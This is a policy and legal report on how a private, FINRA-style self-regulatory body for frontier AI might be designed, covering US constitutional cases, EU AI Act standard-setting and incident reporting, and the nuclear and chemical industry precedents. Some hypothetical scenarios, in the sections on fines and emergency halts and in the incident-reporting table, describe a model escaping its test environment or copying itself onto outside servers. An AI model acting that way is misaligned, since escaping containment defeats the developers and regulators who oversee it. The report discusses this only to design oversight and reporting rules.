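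The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the law in 2024, although one judge dissented on enforcement. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three courts' judgments and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result as before in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit repeated its own earlier result in June 2026. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by that June. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, counts the Fifth Circuit's June decision as that court's third opinion in the litigation.

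Parties on both sides have petitioned the Supreme Court, and the federal government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. A ruling would probably show more about what an AI body could lawfully do than any current AI proposal does.

### FINRA's defeat in the Alpine case

The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the Horseracing Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers and sue them itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce rules, and remove FINRA's directors for cause. The FTC had no comparable powers over the Authority. But the judges expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, and they pointed out that the older decisions in its favour concerned rulemaking and did not consider a challenge to its executive power.

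FINRA had already lost part of a case on enforcement. It had started a fast-track proceeding to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, that would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that expelling the firm before SEC review was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). An expelled brokerage generally has to close, so winning before the SEC a year later would be of little use.

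The ruling was narrow. Early in the case, the court was deciding only whether to block FINRA temporarily, and it let FINRA continue the proceeding as long as expulsion waited for SEC review. In June 2025, FINRA filed a rule to put certain expulsions on hold, which is consistent with that requirement. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA was using executive power throughout it without enough SEC review.

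The majority also noted twice that FINRA was not enforcing a federal law or an SEC regulation against Alpine. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* takes this to suggest that a case about federal law might have come out differently. An AI body that enforced safety duties written by Congress would therefore be more open to constitutional challenge. Chief Justice John Roberts refused to suspend the ruling in March 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

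### Who must appoint the directors

A different objection would apply even if an agency supervised every decision. The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how the government chooses its officers, who are people who hold continuing positions established by law and exercise significant federal authority. The president nominates the most senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking ones. Board members elected by AI companies would not be appointed in any of these ways.

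Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officials examine firms, enforce federal law and write rules without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires. Morgan argues that an AI version would be unconstitutional for the same reason. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, a case that was pending when the essay appeared in August.

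Courts have generally not accepted this argument against private bodies. They first ask whether a body is part of the government, using a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway. Amtrak counted as governmental because Congress had created it by a special law, for government purposes, and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found that the Horseracing Authority failed all three parts. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress acted, and the government had no part in choosing its board. Its directors therefore did not need official appointments.

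The Fifth Circuit said the private nondelegation doctrine keeps Congress from using a private company to get around the appointment rules, because a private body can act only under an agency's control. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argues instead that if Congress gives a private entity government power, its directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. The Justice Department's legal advisers took a similar position in 2007. The Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could adopt that position in place of the Amtrak test.

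Thomas suggests that Congress could name an AI board's first independent governors in the statute, or create a selection committee that includes political representatives. Either would give the government a larger role than it had with the Horseracing Authority, though choosing the first governors once would not give it permanent authority to appoint a majority. Under the test, it would be safer for the developers to incorporate the body themselves and for Congress to recognise it afterwards.

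Congress could instead meet Morgan's objection by having the government appoint the board. The SEC already appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which is legally a private corporation and regulates auditors of listed companies. That board has paid its staff much more than the civil service does, so an AI body built this way could still hire expensive engineers, but the industry would lose its elected seats.

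### The president's control of the supervisor

Until this year, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court approved that protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) but overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. In a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it.

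The decision makes it harder to keep politics out of an AI body's supervision. The president could fire supervisors for approving a strict testing rule or rejecting a lenient one. But the decision also lets defenders of the arrangement explain more simply who is responsible. The private body would answer to the agency, and the agency to the president, whom voters can hold to account. The Sixth Circuit stressed that kind of accountability when it explained why private bodies need government supervision.

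Thomas responds to *Slaughter* by putting the independence in the private board, but this works only if courts continue to treat the board as private. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected members of the accounting board too strongly from removal, because the SEC commissioners who could dismiss them were themselves assumed to be protected. If a court decided that the AI board was also part of the government, it would almost certainly strike down Thomas's rule that only the board can remove its members. The board's independence from the president therefore depends on whether it counts as private, which is the question Morgan and Berry want the courts to reconsider.

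### Frazier's division of functions

In the abstract of *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, posted on Legal Theory Blog, Kevin Frazier makes a case for using private experts. Frazier doubts the government's expertise and thinks other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run entirely by Washington. But Frazier warns that advocates of self-regulation may not fully acknowledge its past failures or the constitutional barriers to it.

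Frazier also wrote the Cato Institute commentary that proposes several small bodies under different agencies. It stresses one barrier, which is that the Constitution requires closer supervision of a private regulator as the regulator gains power. If Congress required a certificate before a developer could release a model, a developer whose certificate was withdrawn could lose billions of dollars and years of research. A court would be unlikely to treat the withdrawal as a private association disciplining a member.

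Frazier would therefore divide the work according to how coercive it is. Private bodies would test and audit, and might also issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs under criteria the government had published. Frazier wants an agency decision or prompt review before a suspension, and the same requirement would apply to any order that made a company hand over information, pay a penalty or leave the market. The statute would send appeals over exclusion to a designated federal court and specify whether a developer could keep a model running under temporary safeguards during an appeal.

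This design would probably satisfy even the Fifth Circuit if the agency acted first, because the private body would then have no enforcement power of its own. It would do less to answer Morgan's argument if the body's staff still exercised significant federal authority, though that argument would be weaker against people who only test and advise. The body would also have much less power than FINRA. Hoefer accepts a similar limit and tells Congress to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty".

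### Writing a testing rule

The AI body might want to require every developer to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Writing such a rule is constitutionally the safest of the powers it might seek. Under *Sunshine Anthracite* and *Consumers' Research*, private experts can write the rule if the supervisor must approve it before it binds anyone. The horseracing cases add that the supervisor should be able to reject or change the rule if it disagrees with the policy. Thomas's design includes both safeguards.

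Frequent updates are riskier. Under the immediate route that Thomas reserves for minor changes, a small adjustment to a passing score could take effect before any official had approved it and determine whether a company may release a model. The supervisor could reduce this risk by approving in advance a method for updating the score and a range within which the body could move it. A change outside that range would need approval before taking effect.

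A developer might also object that its competitors wrote the rule. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in the horseracing case, partly because the statute bars people with a financial interest in the horses from serving on the board. Thomas's industry governors would come from the companies they regulate, so Congress could not rely on the same protection. An independent majority on the board would help, as would a supervisor that closely reviewed any rule that hurt one developer much more than the others. FINRA's board also has industry members, but every FINRA member has more competitors than a frontier developer does.

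### Fining a member

A fine is harder to defend. The developer in the earlier example kept quiet for three weeks after a model broke out of its test environment. If the AI body could investigate the company, demand its records and fine it without the supervisor's approval, the Fifth Circuit would probably find the arrangement unconstitutional. The Sixth Circuit would be more likely to uphold the arrangement if the company could appeal to the supervisor and the supervisor could suspend the fine. Most of the largest American developers have their headquarters in California, where neither circuit's decisions are binding.

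Congress could make the fine much less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge while keeping the private body's expertise. It could require the body to get the supervisor's permission before issuing a subpoena or bringing a charge, and delay payment until the supervisor had approved the fine. Thomas would also let the supervisor punish developers itself, partly to avoid such a challenge. That would make the arrangement more like the SEC's relationship with FINRA, although the supervisor's power to step in does not by itself mean it has approved a particular search or fine.

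These steps would slow enforcement, but an extra month or two does little harm when the dispute is about a past violation. The company keeps operating while it appeals, and if it has already paid, the body can return the money. The penalty still deters developers as long as they expect to pay in the end.

### Halting a model before the government reviews it

Suppose the body learns that a member's model is copying itself onto outside servers. It wants to order the developer to switch the model off immediately, before any government official has looked at the evidence. None of the leading cases clearly supports a private body's power to issue that order.

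Under *Consumers' Research*, the private party could act because its recommendations had no effect until an agency adopted them. This order would have its full effect before any agency saw it, and the Fifth Circuit would almost certainly object to that. The Sixth Circuit was willing to rely on later review for ordinary penalties, but it warned that the courts would be open to a challenge if the Horseracing Authority ever forced a company to close and made later review an "academic exercise".

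The comparison with Alpine is imperfect because a one-day pause of one model would not put Google out of business. A judge might tolerate a short pause that expired unless the supervisor renewed it. But a smaller developer might depend on a single model for almost all its revenue. Even for a large company, a long halt could disrupt hospitals and banks that use the model and send customers to a rival, and winning the appeal would not bring those customers back.

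This makes the emergency halt the most vulnerable of the three powers to a constitutional challenge. Officials can review a testing rule before it takes effect, and a company can appeal a fine before paying it. But a halt loses much of its value if it is delayed, and the official reviewing it would probably have to judge incomplete and highly technical evidence. The constitutional case for prior review is strongest for a halt because the order could do so much damage, but so is the practical case for skipping review, because the model could do so much damage before the review is finished.

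One solution would be for the supervising agency to keep an official on call day and night. The private body would send its evidence and a recommendation, and the official would issue the order to halt in the government's name. Approval might take only minutes. *Consumers' Research* suggests that the official could rely heavily on the private experts, as long as he or she had a real power to refuse. But that case concerned routine calculations of telephone fees, and no court has decided whether the same reasoning covers an emergency order to stop a business. The agency would also need its own statutory power to order the halt, and the developer would need a prompt hearing afterwards.

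The supervisor could also approve the triggers in advance. For example, a rule might require a 24-hour pause whenever a model copied itself outside its developer's systems, and the private body would only confirm that this had happened. The body would have less discretion, but it would still have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. A developer that disputed the facts could argue that the private body had still made the key decision.

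A self-governance body might avoid the problem by requiring developers to agree to emergency halts when they join. In a voluntary body such as SAFA, that agreement would be an ordinary contract. It would be much less voluntary if Congress made membership a condition of selling frontier models. The horseracing law similarly requires people to agree to follow the Authority's rules before they take part in covered races. The Sixth Circuit left open how much they give up by agreeing, and whether the Constitution allows Congress to require the agreement.

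If a body's constitutional power to order a halt is uncertain, that power is especially weak in an emergency, because the developer has to decide within minutes whether to obey. A developer that thought the order unconstitutional could keep the model running while its lawyers asked a judge to block it. Even if the judge upheld the order, the model might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

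## How European law gives legal effect to privately written AI standards

The European Union lets private bodies write AI standards but leaves enforcement to public officials. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, companies gain a legal advantage by following certain privately written standards but are not legally required to follow them. The standards bodies cannot search, fine or stop anyone, so the American dispute over private enforcement hardly arises.

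The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and developers have extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The private standards written so far are for high-risk systems. Frontier developers instead have a code of practice, which has weaker legal effects.

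### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, begins the process by drafting a request that sets a deadline and lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. It consults the standards bodies, which are free to refuse, so that they will find the request acceptable. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, private associations of Europe's national standards bodies. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

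A joint committee called JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Experts from industry, universities and civil society apply to take part through their national bodies. Commission officials attend meetings and point out problems but don't write the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 participants on the committee and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, while 9 percent came from civil society. When the group asked about the risk of capture by large technology firms, the European Commission (2025) replied that inclusiveness was a priority. The AI Standards Hub describes the committee as the most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a committee can be unusually open and still draw most of its members from industry.

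The campaign group also complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force it to comply.

Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it passes, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard then gives companies a presumption of conformity. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

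Suppose an inspector doubts that people can properly oversee a hiring system. A company that designed its own controls has to show that they satisfy the Act, but if it followed a cited standard on human oversight, the inspector has to show that the controls fall short. The Act also lets authorities act against a system that meets all its requirements but still endangers health or safety, so the presumption doesn't protect the company from every order.

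SAFA could not use this route by itself. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, can write harmonised standards. One of them would have to adopt SAFA's text, and the Commission would have to cite it. International recognition is not enough either. The Commission asked for a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's.

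### The fallback if the standards bodies fail

The Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 41*. It must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that departs from the request or gives too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and none expected within a reasonable period. The Commission also consults an advisory forum, and a committee of member states examines the draft.

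Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they put more pressure on companies to follow them, because a company that chooses another method must justify its choice and show that its solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

The fallback gives the Commission some leverage over a slow or uncooperative private body. But the Commission can't yet use it for frontier models, because it must first request standards and had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

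### Voluntary standards as part of EU law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how a voluntary standard can have effects close to those of a law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, even though a private body had written it.

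The Court answered that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It stressed that the Commission had initiated and supervised the drafting, and that the standard had no legal effect until the Commission cited it. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the telephone fund in *Consumers' Research*.

The Court held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish judges in deciding the builder's claim for breach of contract. An AI developer could therefore follow a harmonised standard and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer, just as an American developer could after following industry custom.

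The second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), was about free access to the standards, which standards bodies normally sell and claim copyright over. The two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of three standards on toys and one on the release of nickel, and the Commission refused. The Court annulled the refusal, reasoning that people need access to the law to know their rights and duties.

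The Court also noted that a company can prove compliance without the standard, for example through an individual expert assessment, but that the cost and administrative difficulty may make this impractical. Small AI companies would therefore face the most pressure to use the standard. A company like Google can afford to design its own controls and defend them before a regulator, while a start-up will probably buy the standard and follow it.

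A harmonised standard still lacks legal force in the strict sense, because authorities punish breaches of the Act, not breaches of the standard. In the US, by contrast, when an agency incorporates a private standard into a regulation, authorities can punish breaches of the standard itself.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. It revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Kroet (2025) reported that by April 2025 the two bodies had told Euronews the work would run into 2026, and the Commission was considering "alternative solutions".

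The first standard approved under the AI Act was EN 18286, which covers how a provider of high-risk AI manages quality throughout a system's life. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard would not gain its main legal benefit until the Commission cited it. The Commission's decision to do so became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

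The whole process took about three years and five months. Drafting took most of that time, and the Commission's review after publication took about three months, so faster approval by a supervisor would have saved little time. The other standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

Even the first standard has an uncertain legal effect, because Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity for requirements in one section of the Act, while the duty to have a quality management system is in the next. Lawmakers evidently expected the presumption to cover both sections, since a 2026 amendment describes it that way. But a regulator or a rival could still argue from the older wording that it doesn't cover the quality management duty.

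The delay changed the law's timetable. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Duties for systems in listed uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

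The Omnibus cites both the late standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act as reasons for the postponement. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so another missed deadline will not postpone the duties unless they pass another amendment. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time to deal with an Act that overregulates high-risk AI.

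CEN and CENELEC have no power over AI companies, but their delay in writing standards helped postpone those companies' legal duties by 16 months. A US statute that relied on an industry body to write the detailed rules would carry the same risk. Thomas's proposal to let the supervisor impose its own rule after a missed deadline resembles Europe's common specifications, but the European experience suggests that a government with such a power may still prefer to extend the deadline.

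### The code of practice for frontier models

The Commission organized the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and 13 independent experts led it, so the Code is not industry self-governance in the sense of SAFA. AI companies were among the more than 1,000 participants who commented. The experts finished the Code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, developers should assess dangerous capabilities, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

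Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The European Commission says in a notice about the start of enforcement that most of the relevant providers have signed.

The Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including Meta, which refused to sign the code. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and that other companies may get more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

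The code gives no presumption of conformity. A signatory that breaks it risks a fine only if its conduct also breaks the Act. The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power, noting that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission still publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

### Fines and recalls since August 2026

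The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents and test a model. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

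The strongest power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €300 million.

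The Commission would normally have to give the provider at least ten working days to respond before requiring such a measure, but if the matter is too urgent, it may act first and hear the provider afterwards. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding, but it doesn't have to. On paper, then, it could ask for a model's withdrawal on the day it learned of a danger, though its staff might not be able to gather enough evidence that quickly.

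The Omnibus gave the AI Office additional powers over applications that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, seal its records and order corrective action. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys. But if a national authority asks the AI Office to deal with a suspected violation, it can take up to four months to announce whether it will act.

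These powers are much greater than any SAFA would have, but they are powers over the European market. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not necessarily stop its developer from running it on servers in the United States. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when some of the most dangerous incidents could happen.

### Reporting a serious incident

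A developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't turn that phrase into a number of days for these models, but the code of practice does. For high-risk systems the Act itself sets the deadlines, which Latham & Watkins, a law firm, summarises in a note on the Commission's draft guidance. In both cases these are the latest dates for a first report, counted from when the company learns of the incident or of its product's involvement:

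| Type of incident | High-risk system, under the Act | Model with systemic risk, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. Under the code, a signatory normally sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

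The code covers a model that copies itself onto outside servers more clearly than California's law does, because it requires the developer to report this even if nobody is hurt. But it allows five days for the report, which is a long time in such an emergency. The 24-hour rule imagined for SAFA would require a much faster report, and would also cover a model that left its test environment without causing a serious breach.

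Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, an authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days. If the company reports as late as the law allows, the authority could meet its deadline by acting nine days after the company learned of a failure in critical infrastructure, or 17 days after it learned of a death. Other laws may involve officials earlier. For example, operators of essential services such as power grids must warn national cybersecurity authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours.

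The reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that define those systems begin to apply. The duty for models with systemic risk is already in force, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to act on a report.

CEN and CENELEC contribute before an incident, by writing standards such as EN 18286. This standard covers the quality management system that the Act requires, which must include a procedure for reporting serious incidents. CEN and CENELEC have no part in the response itself. Companies don't report to them, and they cannot investigate an incident or order anyone to switch off a model.

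## Whether industry bodies founded after disasters made their members comply

The law limits how an industry body may punish a member that disobeys, but companies also respond to financial incentives, embarrassment and fear of government. Three US industries built or strengthened such a body after a catastrophe, and some evidence shows how their members behaved.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Electricity grid |
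|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Bhopal, December 1984 | Northeast blackout, August 2003 |
| Response | New inspection body after about 9 months | US code of conduct after almost 5 years | Binding standards after almost 4 years |
| Sanctions | Costlier insurance, pressure on the company's board | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Fines of $1 million or more per violation per day |
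| Measured result | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no comparison group | No cut in pollution, possibly fewer accidents | Fewer outages caused by trees, but no comparison group |

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The nuclear industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts. INPO opened that December under a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. No law required companies to join, but every operator of a US nuclear plant did.

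The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants with teams that include staff from other operators. As of 2011, a team of about 20 visited each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies who joined for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then wrote their report. INPO grades plants from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and keeps its reports confidential.

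INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a poor grade can affect a plant's insurance premium and coverage, and INPO can take its complaints to the company's board. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

The insurance pressure comes partly from the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

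The standard account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman, quoted in Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry, so chief executives had a strong reason to police one another. INPO showed them each other's grades at a closed annual meeting, which embarrassed those near the bottom.

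Rees judged INPO highly successful, but attributed this only partly to peer pressure. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), list the advantages Rees saw: few companies, little competition between them, and a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." The phrase refers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

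By the late 2000s, unplanned reactor shutdowns had fallen nearly tenfold, and workers' exposure to radiation was about a sixth of its 1985 level. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this lack of a comparison group is typical of concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at the same time.

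### INPO's warnings at Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant run by Philadelphia Electric, and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low," and the two met privately in April 1986. That autumn INPO inspected again and raised the grade to 4.

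On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. NRC investigators had confirmed the reports before the order, according to Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988).

By then 27 months had passed since INPO's first warning. INPO had correctly identified a management problem but could not make the company fix it. The better grade a few months before the shutdown also suggests that its inspectors missed how bad things were in the control room. The NRC was also slow. Its own report had criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman had met the chief executive that November. But once the NRC had proof of a specific violation, it could stop the reactors, and the company had to obey.

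Most of this chronology comes from a letter that Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988, which the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In the letter, Pate describes a company that resisted INPO even after the shutdown. In December 1987 the chief operating officer at first refused to let INPO see the company's interviews with its staff. When INPO read them, it found a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

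Austin told the NRC that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues" and resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, says the resignation followed INPO's unusually critical report. If so, INPO changed the company's leadership by appealing to the managers' superiors, but only after a government order had stopped the plant from producing electricity. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest penalty against a utility until then (NRC correspondence, 1988).

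INPO and the NRC still work together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes US nuclear safety to other countries.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care the next year. The US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it compulsory for its members in October 1989. Public opinion was a large part of the reason. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

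Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. In principle, a company could meet its duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never done so.

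To test whether this worked, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the study's relative scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. After 1990, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

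This pattern fits two of the obstacles discussed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Poor performers may join to deflect scrutiny (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once they can claim membership (moral hazard).

The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution than that it made pollution worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the yearly gap was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier.

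A deeper problem is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to get around this by looking for factors that push a company to join but don't directly affect the plant they are studying. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would bring in its Louisiana plant too. The pressure in New Jersey wouldn't otherwise change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.

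An early draft of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no clear effect on average. The version published in 2013, with 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. A result that changes this much between versions depends heavily on the sample and the model. The method also assumes that Dow's engineers in Louisiana, for example, learn nothing useful from a clean-up in New Jersey, which is doubtful. Still, neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

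The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents, which are closer to the extreme events an AI body would have to prevent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants.

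Either figure would be a real success, but the evidence is thin. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that member plants had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only after the model estimates how many accidents member plants would have had without the programme. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

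Their explanation for the difference is plausible. An accident costs the company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. If the same holds for AI, an industry body should find it easier to get developers to guard against the theft of their models than against harms that fall mostly on people outside the company.

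The industry responded to its early critics with outside verification. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, although accidents are so rare that a study can easily miss a modest improvement.

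These results give reason to doubt that certified auditors alone would make SAFA effective. The industry is more positive. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017, but it does not compare members with non-members.

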